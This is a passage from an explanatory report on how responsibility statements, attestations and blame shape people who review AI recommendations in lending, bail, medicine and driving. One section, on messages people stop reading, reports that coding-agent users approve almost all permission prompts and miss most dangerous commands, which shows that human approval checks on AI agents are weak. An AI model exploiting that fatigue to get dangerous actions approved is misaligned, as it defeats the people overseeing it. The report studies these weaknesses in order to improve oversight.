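Some of the trial's records are inconsistent. According to the article, Liu and Wu preregistered the study before collecting data, but according to the protocol, which cites a different record number, they did so before formal analysis. ISRCTN lists the first doctor's enrolment on 1 December 2025 but ethics approval on 27 December. These may be clerical mistakes. The trial entered the clinical registry only in June 2026, months after it ended. The journal's editor made an exception to the usual rule because the risk of bias seemed low, but advised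 readers to assess claims about effectiveness carefully.

The group sizes are also unusual. The article describes simple randomisation, which is like rolling a four-sided die for each doctor. With the 96 doctors left after exclusions, this would put exactly 24 in every group only about once in 900 trials. The platform probably filled the groups to a quota, which would be harmless but isn't the method the article describes.

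The protocol and the article also describe equal responsibility differently. In the protocol, the doctor shares responsibility with the AI system. In the article, the statements set out the boundary between clinicians and the algorithm's developers. A doctor might reasonably expect a company to take responsibility for its half, but software cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a patient's family.

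Even if the effect is real, the prompt appears only when the reviewer and the AI disagree, so it doesn't help when both make the same mistake. If the loan officer and the AI system both rely on a forged payslip, they will agree, and she will close the file without seeing the prompt. The method also requires her to record her own view first, which adds work to every file. A bank that already asks its officers to do this could add the prompt with little extra work and test its effect on half of them.

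### Signing first, signing last and swearing an oath

Researchers can test whether the timing of an attestation matters by moving the signature line. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. In one of their laboratory experiments, 37% of participants who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In another experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage would raise their premiums. An attractive explanation was that signing at the top reminded people of their standards before they had a chance to lie.

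In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a group that included all the original authors, reported five further experiments and a direct replication with 1,235 participants, none of which found that signing first made people more honest. In 2021, independent researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the data from the car insurer, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The paper therefore gives a bank no good reason to expect that moving "I have reviewed this application" from the bottom of the screen to the top will help.

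There is stronger evidence that a pledge's wording matters than that its position does. Zickfeld and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), tested 21 oaths with 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money and then reported their income for tax, and they could understate it. Everyone who took an oath did so before reporting, so the experiment compared wordings without varying the timing. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best, which is a good reason to test an attestation before relying on it.

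An attestation is meant to secure more than honesty, though. The participants in the tax game knew their true income and only had to decide whether to report it. A loan officer who confirms a wrongful refusal usually believes it is correct, so an oath to be honest would not alert her to the mistake. The oath might still stop her from clicking "I have checked the payslip" when she has not. For that to work, the statement has to describe a specific action, unlike "I take responsibility for this decision", which can hardly be a lie whatever she did.

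### Officials and managers

In three experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined how people in the Netherlands used advice from algorithms in decisions about teachers' employment. The first two, with 605 and 904 participants, did not find that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. The second found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Experiments like these cannot reproduce the scrutiny that public officials work under.

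In the third experiment, the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this selective use of advice. They ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

If so, a vivid example of failure and the knowledge that the public is watching may have had an effect that an on-screen message might not. But exposure to the scandal was not random, so the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants all along. They may also have given the survey answers they thought proper on a sensitive subject. The randomised follow-up on accountability that Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed is a better test.

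Organisations often hear that holding managers accountable will reduce discrimination, but according to *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), nobody had tested this with a field experiment in a workplace before. Laboratory participants typically answer for their decisions once, to a stranger. Managers who evaluate the same staff every year and loan officers who close files every day have time to learn whether anyone reads their answers.

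## Can responsibility wording make decisions worse?

Responsibility wording can make decisions worse if it changes which choice is safest for the reviewer without changing which choice is best. A loan officer who fears blame may protect herself by rejecting a good recommendation or following a bad one. She may also write reasons to defend a choice she has already made, or stop reading a message that appears on every file. There is good evidence that people follow recommendations more than the information in them justifies and that they stop reading repeated prompts, but much weaker evidence that they override recommendations needlessly.

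### When an override is worth the risk

A simple model, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, shows how blame can push a reviewer either way. Suppose the officer cares only about blame and effort, and let:

- p be her probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong
- A be the blame she expects for approving wrong advice
- O be the blame she expects for overriding right advice
- J be the effort of justifying an override.

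"Approving" here means accepting the AI's advice, even if the advice is to refuse a loan. If she approves it, she faces blame only if it is wrong, so her expected cost is pA. If she overrides it, she faces blame only if it was right, and she must write the justification in any case, so her expected cost is (1 − p)O + J. She overrides when pA is greater than (1 − p)O + J. Adding pO to both sides and dividing by A + O gives the rule:

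p > (O + J) / (A + O)

| Situation | A | O | J | Overrides when p exceeds | If she thinks the AI is 40% likely to be wrong | If she thinks it is 60% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no reasons required | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | Approves | Overrides |
| Light blame for approving, reasons required for overrides | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.75 | Approves | Approves |
| Heavy blame for approving, reasons required for overrides | 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.375 | Overrides | Overrides |

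If both mistakes do equal harm, the first row gives the best rule: override whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. In the second row, an officer approves ten files on which the AI is 60% likely to be wrong, and lets through about six errors when overriding would have caused about four. In the third, she overrides ten files on which the AI is 40% likely to be wrong, and makes about six errors when approving would have caused about four. Heavy blame for approvals produces these needless overrides.

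The second row combines lighter blame with a demand for reasons. If A stayed at 8, the demand alone would raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56. The demand can't lower the threshold, because J applies only when the officer overrides the AI. If J is as large as A, the threshold reaches 1, and the officer has no reason to override even when she is certain that the AI is wrong. A long override form could have this effect in an office where nobody questions approvals. The Home Office's IPIC tool also requires reasons only for overrides, though we can't tell from the model how much this affects officials.

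J would cancel out if the bank required the same reasons for every decision, or for a random tenth of all decisions. Either change would lower the threshold in the second row from 0.75 to 0.67. The rest of the bias would remain because the blame is still uneven. But if the bank kept requiring reasons for every override and added only a tenth of the approvals, the threshold would fall only to 0.74. Sampling approvals would then help mainly by making careless ones more likely to be discovered, which raises A.

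Wordings may also differ in effect because they change different terms in the model. "You are responsible for this decision" plausibly raises both A and O, and doubling both in the first row leaves the threshold at 0.50. "You will answer for any wrong recommendation you approve" raises only A. "Justify your departure from the recommendation" raises J and probably O. Heavier blame for wrong approvals can be justified, since a threshold of one third would be right if wrong approvals did twice as much harm as wrong overrides.

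### Defensive decisions

A defensive decision protects the person who makes it but is worse for the people it affects. Loan officers have an incentive to make such decisions because a default is easy to trace to the officer who granted the loan, while a wrongful refusal usually goes unnoticed.

Suppose a discovered mistake brings 8 units of blame, and every bad loan is discovered but only one in eight wrongful refusals is. When the AI recommends granting a loan, A is 8 and O is effectively 1. With J at 1, the officer overrides if she sees more than a 22% chance that the AI is wrong. When it recommends refusal, A is effectively 1 and O is 8, so the threshold is 100% and she never overrides. She therefore turns down some good applicants whichever way the AI advises, and looks prudent in doing so.

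Bail judges have a similar problem, because a defendant in jail can't show that release would have been safe. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. Rates of pretrial misconduct, such as missing a court date, changed little, so the extra caution seems to have done little for the public.

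Those judges protected themselves by following advice. Direct evidence that blame makes people reject good advice is harder to find. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla propose one way this could happen. People who expect more accountability examine advice more critically, so an adviser's accuracy rate may draw their attention to the cases it gets wrong. They designed an experiment on house valuations to test this hypothesis.

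Extra overrides could make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. This suggests that an employer shouldn't count a rise in overrides as proof of better oversight, though the study does not show that fear of blame caused the judges' overrides.

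The bank can reduce defensive decisions by re-examining a random sample of refusals, whether or not the officer agreed with the AI. If the bank discovered half of all wrongful refusals instead of an eighth, her threshold for overriding a recommended refusal would fall from 1 to 0.75, and her threshold for overriding a recommended loan would rise from 0.22 to 0.42. The examiner should judge her on what the file showed at the time, since some sensible loans will default.

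### The recommendation as cover

An officer may also follow advice she doubts because she would suffer less for a mistake she shares with the AI than for one she makes alone. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this formally. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. Either mistake carries a penalty, which is larger if the decision also went against the recommendation.

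Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 8 to each mistake, plus another 8 if the mistake went against the recommendation. With no recommendation, she would release anyone whose risk was at most 50%. That threshold would fall to 33% after a recommendation to jail and rise to 67% after a recommendation to release. Her risk estimates already account for the information in the recommendation, so the shift comes only from self-protection. It also leads her to ignore courtroom evidence that would otherwise have changed her mind.

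In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) looked for such an effect in real decisions in Kentucky. Soon after an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge with details of the case. These could include a points-based algorithm's rating of the defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court as low, moderate or high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. In June 2011, a new state law started recommending release without money, or "lenient bail", for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was calculated.

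Judges could already hear the risk level, so this recommendation should have changed nothing if its only effect was to inform them about risk. Albright suggests that it instead reduced the blame they would face for one kind of mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect criticism, but if state law recommended the release, some of that criticism falls on the legislature.

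Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released without money bail. If the judge expects 10 units of blame for misconduct, lenient bail has an expected downside of 2 units for her. Requiring money might have a downside of 1.5, because the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail for no good reason, so she requires it. If the recommendation cuts the blame to 6, the expected downside of lenient bail falls to 1.2 and she grants it, although she thinks the defendant is exactly as risky as before.

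Albright's data covered about 131,000 cases. She first compared the change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation before or after the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

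She then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off for high risk. Scores of 13 and 14 indicated almost the same risk, but only a score of 13 came with a recommendation.

| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off for high risk | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the law | 12.7 |
| Before the law | 6.5 |
| Difference, attributed to the recommendation | 6.2 |

The gap that existed before the law came from the labels "moderate" and "high" and from a jump in earlier felony convictions at the same score. Subtracting that gap removes both influences, as long as neither changed after the law.

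But the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without an algorithm.

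The study shows convincingly that the recommendation changed decisions, but is less convincing about why. Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected, and some may have felt bound to respect the legislature. Judges probably weren't avoiding the effort of overriding, because they only had to give the court employee a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The study also doesn't show that decisions got worse. The state wanted less money bail, and the recommendation helped reduce it. The danger is that judges may also follow a wrong recommendation, because it protects them from blame just as much.

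The cover a recommendation gives does not affect every judge equally. An issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms built around risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings can fit with Albright's results, because she measured the first bail decision, not how many people ended up in jail. Some defendants who avoided money bail might otherwise have paid it and gone home.

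Fear of standing alone also appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which describes a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job centre clerks could reject the system's result, but early statistics suggested they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was lack of time, but clerks also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In the model, lack of time raises J and fear of supervisors raises O. Confidence in the system is a less likely explanation, since 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that the system was useless in their daily work.

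One remedy is to make officers justify agreeing with the system as well as overriding it. A supervisor can ask about a random sample of approvals and accept "the system recommended it" as a fact about the case but not as a reason for the decision. Following the recommendation then gives officers much less protection from blame. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest instead withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. The officer loses some information, but she can't use the recommendation as an excuse and must rely on what she knows. Their argument is theoretical, so a bank would still have to test whether its officers decide uncertain cases better without advice.

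### Reasons written after the choice

A box for reasons beside the "Reject" button usually opens after the officer has decided, so she looks for a reason that will satisfy whoever reads it, which may not be the one that persuaded her. When a Kentucky judge gave "flight risk" as a reason, nobody reading it later could tell whether it summed up careful thinking or was the quickest way to end the phone call.

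Demanding reasons only for overrides adds a second problem, because the bank then collects explanations only for decisions in which someone disagreed with the AI. Some of these will be weak, as in any set of hurried explanations. A manager who reads them may conclude that officers override too easily, without ever seeing that the reasons for agreeing with the AI were no better.

If the bank asked about a random sample of files that included approvals, the manager could compare the two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* proposes related measures for people who supervise AI agents, including job designs that remove incentives to approve by default and monitoring that flags low-quality approvals.

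### When accountability is relaxed

A bank might introduce strict reviews after a scandal and drop them once decisions improve. Research on bias suggests the improvement may not last. Solomon, Hall and Muir (2022), in *When and Why Bias Suppression Is Difficult to Sustain*, found that people who set aside their own preferences while they were accountable tended to reverse their earlier, less biased choice when they later faced a similar decision with less accountability.

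The researchers attribute this to regret. People who have acted against their instincts wonder what would have happened if they had followed them, wish they had, and do so next time if nobody is watching. Roddel (2021), in *Does accountability always work?*, gives the example of a manager who avoids favouring a friend while under scrutiny and favours him once the scrutiny ends.

The evidence includes US Supreme Court justices' decisions on issues they later revisited, where the bias was political ideology. It also includes two experiments, one in which people recalled their own decisions and one in which they imagined a situation. The court decisions are real, but the justices were not randomly assigned to high or low accountability, and their decisions cannot directly show regret. The experiments can test the explanation better, but they rely on recalled and imagined choices.

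The researchers found that people who had started with little accountability tended to stick to their biased choices after it increased. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were proud of those choices and thought them right. The finding is evidence against the simpler explanation that people behave well only while someone is watching, because accountability should then improve decisions even when it arrives late.

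None of this research involved AI advice, and a political preference is different from a habit of trusting a computer. The research is most relevant to a loan officer who favours certain kinds of applicants and overrides the AI on their behalf. Checking a small sample of her files for years is probably better than reading all of them for a month. The checks should also begin on her first day, before she has any biased decisions to defend.

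### Messages people stop reading

A responsibility statement that appears in the same grey box on every file may soon become boilerplate and have no effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow (2026)* cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate.

The best recent figures come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often after asking permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the tool approve 97% of its permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

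Anthropic reports a more telling experiment in the same article. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing the prompts with the automated check.

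Interviews and incident reports support the general finding. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines more than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for users to judge what they were approving.

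Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its tool proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans appear less often and give more detail about what will happen, so users may read them more carefully. But users may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

The obvious solution is to prompt rarely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* describes two ways to do this. The agent can ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, or it can work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. Anthropic says sandboxing cut its tool's prompts by 84%. A loan office has no sandbox, but it could show its message only on doubtful files, such as those where the officer's first answer differs from the AI's, as in the trial with doctors.

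If the bank shows the message only on doubtful files, officers will miss the errors in the other files, but the testers' results suggest that they could still catch more errors overall. If officers who see few messages stay as alert as testers early in a session, they will catch about 17% of the errors in the files that carry one. Officers who see a message on every file might catch about 5% once they are used to it. Showing the message only on doubtful files would therefore catch more errors if those files contained more than about 30% of them. But even testers early in a session missed five dangerous commands in six, so a rare message still needs to describe what might be wrong with the file.

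## Whom do others blame when a person has approved a wrong AI recommendation?

Observers usually blame a person who followed bad AI advice more than they blame the AI, but less than they would if the person had decided alone. When a patient is harmed, jurors in the United States seem more willing to hold a doctor liable for rejecting AI advice than for following it. Whether this blame is fair depends on what the person could have known and done.

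### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects the technology by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so more cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from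 another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that much of the blame stopped with them. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running, and designers had decided what the operators could see. She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which the safety driver at the wheel faced possible criminal charges. She chose these famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they show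 that moral crumple zones can arise but not how common they are.

### What an approval line adds

An approval line could create a moral crumple zone in an ordinary office. Suppose a bank's AI system misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, and a loan officer confirms 30 wrongful refusals in a month. Her name is on all 30 forms, under "I have reviewed this application and confirm the decision." The forms don't name the developer who built the payslip reader, the manager who bought it, or whoever set her hourly quota of files. An investigator who starts with the forms will find her first and may look no further. The bank also has a motive to stop there, because retraining one officer is cheaper than replacing the system.

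The opposing argument is that applicants deserve a named decision-maker. Someone who has been refused a loan needs a person who can explain the refusal, review the file and change the result. If nobody signs, the bank can say that the computer decided. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, describe two versions of this worry. People who deserve punishment may use an automated system to avoid it, and a system's designer may distance itself from a wrong by blaming the algorithm. They give the example of Facebook, which blamed its algorithm for creating antisemitic advertising categories.

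The applicant has a strong claim to an answer and a remedy, but this doesn't require the person who answers to take all the blame. A bank could name the officer as the person who will reconsider the case, and a manager as the person who is accountable for the system. If the officer can neither see the evidence nor reverse a refusal, naming her does almost nothing for the applicant and exposes her to blame.

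### How people judge an adviser

In two online experiments with 200 and 194 US participants, Lima and colleagues tested how people assign responsibility for bail decisions. Each participant read about eight real defendants from Florida, whom a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS had assessed. In the first experiment, a judge followed advice from either an AI program or another human judge. In the second, either the AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants also learned whether the defendant had reoffended within two years, then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

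In both experiments, participants' ratings of an AI and a human did not differ significantly on how far each had caused the outcome, deserved blame or should compensate those harmed. Participants did expect more of humans beforehand, seeing them as having more authority and skill, and more of a duty to protect defendants' rights or prevent further crimes. Blame and compensation received the lowest ratings, so participants did not blame either the AI or the human very much.

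Whether the adviser or decision-maker was a human or an AI, participants agreed most with the statement that it should justify its advice or decision. This supports the argument that people want somebody, or at least something, to give them reasons.

Participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice, who is the person who matters most here. If they blamed an AI adviser as much as a human one, they may have blamed the judge less as a result. But separate ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they may instead have blamed her just as much as they would have without any advice.

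Participants also assigned more responsibility of every kind, particularly blame, when the advice or decision was to grant bail. This fits the incentive for bail judges and loan officers to make defensive decisions.

### Drivers with a warning system

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people to judge the person who received the AI's advice. In their main study, 746 participants each read one story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while another car approached with right of way. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some stories and inactive in others, and each story ended with a crash or a narrow escape. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100.

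Another 194 people then read the crash story with a warning system that did not use AI.

| Story | Change in the driver's rating when the system was active | Change in the system's rating when it was active |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| System without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants held the driver less responsible for the crash when the AI assistant was active, but they still rated the driver 68 points higher than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they gave the two about equal responsibility, so the assistant received much more credit for a success than blame for a failure. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants described it as a tool even while they held it responsible.

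The researchers conclude that people divide responsibility between a driver and a warning system only if the system uses AI. The results support this for the system, whose responsibility rating rose only when it used AI. They are less convincing for the driver, whose rating fell by 28 points with the AI system and 17 points with the ordinary one. The 17-point drop was not significant in the researchers' model, but the two drops may not differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 11 points, with an interval from about -4 to 26. Perhaps people partly excuse a driver whenever a warning system is active, with or without AI.

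The study varied whether the assistant was active, but not whether its warning was right. The driver in the study had only moments to react, whereas the loan officer can, in principle, check the recommendation against the file.

### Paying to punish someone who took bad advice

Most of these studies asked people for their opinions, but *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* measured how much people would pay to punish someone. Sixty decision-makers first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, either from the language model GPT-4 or from another person.

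A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each combination, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker. The points were worth real money, and the researchers carried out one punishment decision from each of a randomly selected tenth of the evaluators.

| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Average points spent on punishment |
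|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about 20% compared with having no advice, and it made almost no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Ignoring generous advice increased the punishment by about 13%. The sample was large enough to detect a one-point difference between AI and human advice with high probability, so an AI adviser probably isn't a much better or worse excuse than a human one.

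Evaluators also divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible). For selfish choices that followed selfish advice, they assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (37.79) than to an AI adviser (35.74). This comparison was exploratory, and the two-point difference may be too small for anyone to pay extra to act on it. The slider also made evaluators consider both parties, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker.

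On both measures, most of the responsibility stayed with the person who chose. But these people knew that their choice was selfish, whereas a wrong recommendation misleads the loan officer about the facts. Observers might blame her less because she was misled, or more because it was her job to catch the system's errors.

### Four ways a doctor can use advice

Patients who are harmed can sue, and in the US a jury of ordinary people may decide whether the doctor is liable. Legal scholars have argued that this risk would discourage doctors from following unusual AI recommendations. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the idea with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults acting as jurors. Each read one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and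 the patient was harmed. They then judged the doctor's liability.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to undermine the use of AI systems in medicine and may even encourage it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three earlier researchers, put the American evidence more bluntly. They write that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable when the doctors reject AI recommendations. Their own trial concerns legal systems where court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, decide liability. The difference matters because an expert should know more than a juror about how often AI recommendations are wrong.

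The four stories distinguish usual from unusual advice, not right from wrong advice. A reviewer would want to know how people judge her for accepting or rejecting right and wrong advice, but courts mainly see two of those four combinations.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepts it | The patient usually does well, and nobody sues | The patient may come to harm, and the doctor can point to the advice in her defence |
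| The doctor rejects it | The patient may come to harm, and the patient's lawyer can point to the advice | The doctor may have prevented harm, and nobody sues |

Jurors therefore see cases in which rejecting the AI's advice ended badly, but hardly ever those in which it saved a patient. They can also assume the advice was right because a patient died after a doctor rejected it, even though the patient might have died anyway.

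This hindsight can be strong in lawsuits against radiologists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied such cases. He observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too, and it becomes hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

An AI system could increase the blame on a radiologist who disagreed with it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. If the radiologist dismissed a spot the AI had marked and it proved to be a tumour, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the mark. The jury won't see the false alarms she was right to dismiss. If 95 of every 100 such marks were false (an invented figure), a juror who knew this might think the dismissal reasonable, but one who saw only the marked tumour might think it careless.

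If jurors punish a rejection more than an acceptance, doctors have the same reason as bail judges to accept advice they doubt.

### What clinicians expect

Clinicians expect much of the blame to fall on them. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews and focus groups with 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands. One doctor said, "I'm the one signing the treatment orders," and asked how much of the blame the developers would bear if the AI's advice was wrong. Another doctor, who used an AI system that reads chest X-rays, thought patients might blame the doctor and not the system if it wrongly recommended invasive tests.

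Of the 40, 28 thought that clinicians should bear the main responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought that responsibility should be partly shared. At least 11 people must have held both views, which are compatible because someone can be mainly responsible without being solely responsible. It is less clear who they thought should share the responsibility, because the article's table refers to sharing between clinicians and the AI, which cannot compensate anyone, while its text refers to developers or the wider institution.

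Clinicians also worried that the AI's audit logs do not feed into the trust's investigations of serious incidents. If so, an investigator could easily find the doctor's signature but never see what the system recommended, and the doctor could become a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one participant thought a patient's suicide would be the psychiatrist's fault even if an AI system had given the advice, because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

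These are expectations, and patients or jurors may behave differently. Nouis and colleagues interviewed no patients, and 18 of the 58 staff they invited did not take part. But even a mistaken fear of blame can affect a doctor's decisions. In a research brief reported by Healthcare in Europe, researchers warn that society may expect doctors to know when to trust AI and when to override it. They call this expectation unrealistic and think it could lead to burnout and more errors.

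### When blame is fair

Experiments can show whom people blame but not whom they ought to blame. Lima and colleagues trace the two conditions for fair blame back to Aristotle. The person must have acted freely (control) and understood what they were doing (knowledge). Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person could easily have found out and should have.

Lima and colleagues also describe the path model of blame, a psychological theory of the steps people take in deciding whether to blame someone. People first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether she did so on purpose. If she did not, they ask whether she had a duty to prevent it and whether she could have done so. The theory describes what people do, but its last two questions are also good ones for a fair investigator to ask.

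Now suppose the loan officer has 20 seconds per file, and comparing the income figure with the payslip takes five minutes. Even if she spent all her time on these comparisons, she could check only one file in 15. She would miss about 93% of the wrong figures unless something told her which files to doubt. If she could not open payslips at all, she would miss every wrong figure that wasn't obvious from her screen.

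Her click caused the refusals, and the bank may have given her a duty to prevent wrongful ones. But she could not have prevented most of them, and she had no way of knowing which they were. Blaming her for those errors would be unfair, even if she had clicked "You are responsible for this decision" on every file. Even if she blamed herself, it would be unfair for others to blame her, since people in the drone experiment felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

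She took the job and the salary knowing that she would have to answer for these decisions. Accepting a role can give someone a duty to explain what happened and help put it right, but she still didn't have time to read a payslip. If the bank wants somebody to bear the cost of errors however careful they were, it should bear that cost itself, since it chose the system and profits from the speed.

She is still open to some criticism. An annual income of £19 on the screen should make her stop, even if she has only 20 seconds. If she signs "I have reviewed this application" when she has looked only at the recommendation, she knows the statement is false. She could also have told her manager that nobody can check files at this pace, although blaming her for silence would be harsh if she had good reason to fear losing her job.

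Her manager meets both conditions much more clearly. He set the pace, could have changed it, and could have worked out with simple arithmetic that nobody could keep to it and check the files. He also required staff to sign a statement that he should have known was usually untrue. If the developers knew that their system misread payslips from people with two jobs and did not tell the bank, they also deserve blame.

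If a loan officer has ten minutes per file, the payslip on her screen and the authority to approve the loan, but confirms a wrong refusal without looking, she could have known about the error and prevented the harm. Her signature records a duty that she was able to fulfill.

The experiments on bail, driving and selfish choices did not vary how much time the person had or what evidence they could see, so they can't show whether observers would judge these two officers differently. A researcher could test this by giving people different accounts of the same wrongful refusal. Some would read that the officer had 20 seconds and no payslip, and others that she had ten minutes and the full file. Half of each group would also read that she had signed "I have reviewed this application." If the signature made people blame the hurried officer more for the error itself, it would have made her a moral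 crumple zone.

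## When does the law treat an approval as a human decision?

The law usually treats an approval as a human decision only if the reviewer understood the AI's recommendation, considered the relevant information and could have changed the outcome. The reviewer's name on the form is not enough, and neither is a line such as "You are responsible for this decision." In the EU, a credit score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily enough.

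A refused applicant's file may read "Refused by R. Patel after review" whether Ms Patel spent ten minutes with the payslips or clicked "Accept recommendation" two seconds after the file opened. The difference matters to the applicant because the EU, the UK and California all give people extra rights when no human really decided.

### When the score is the decision

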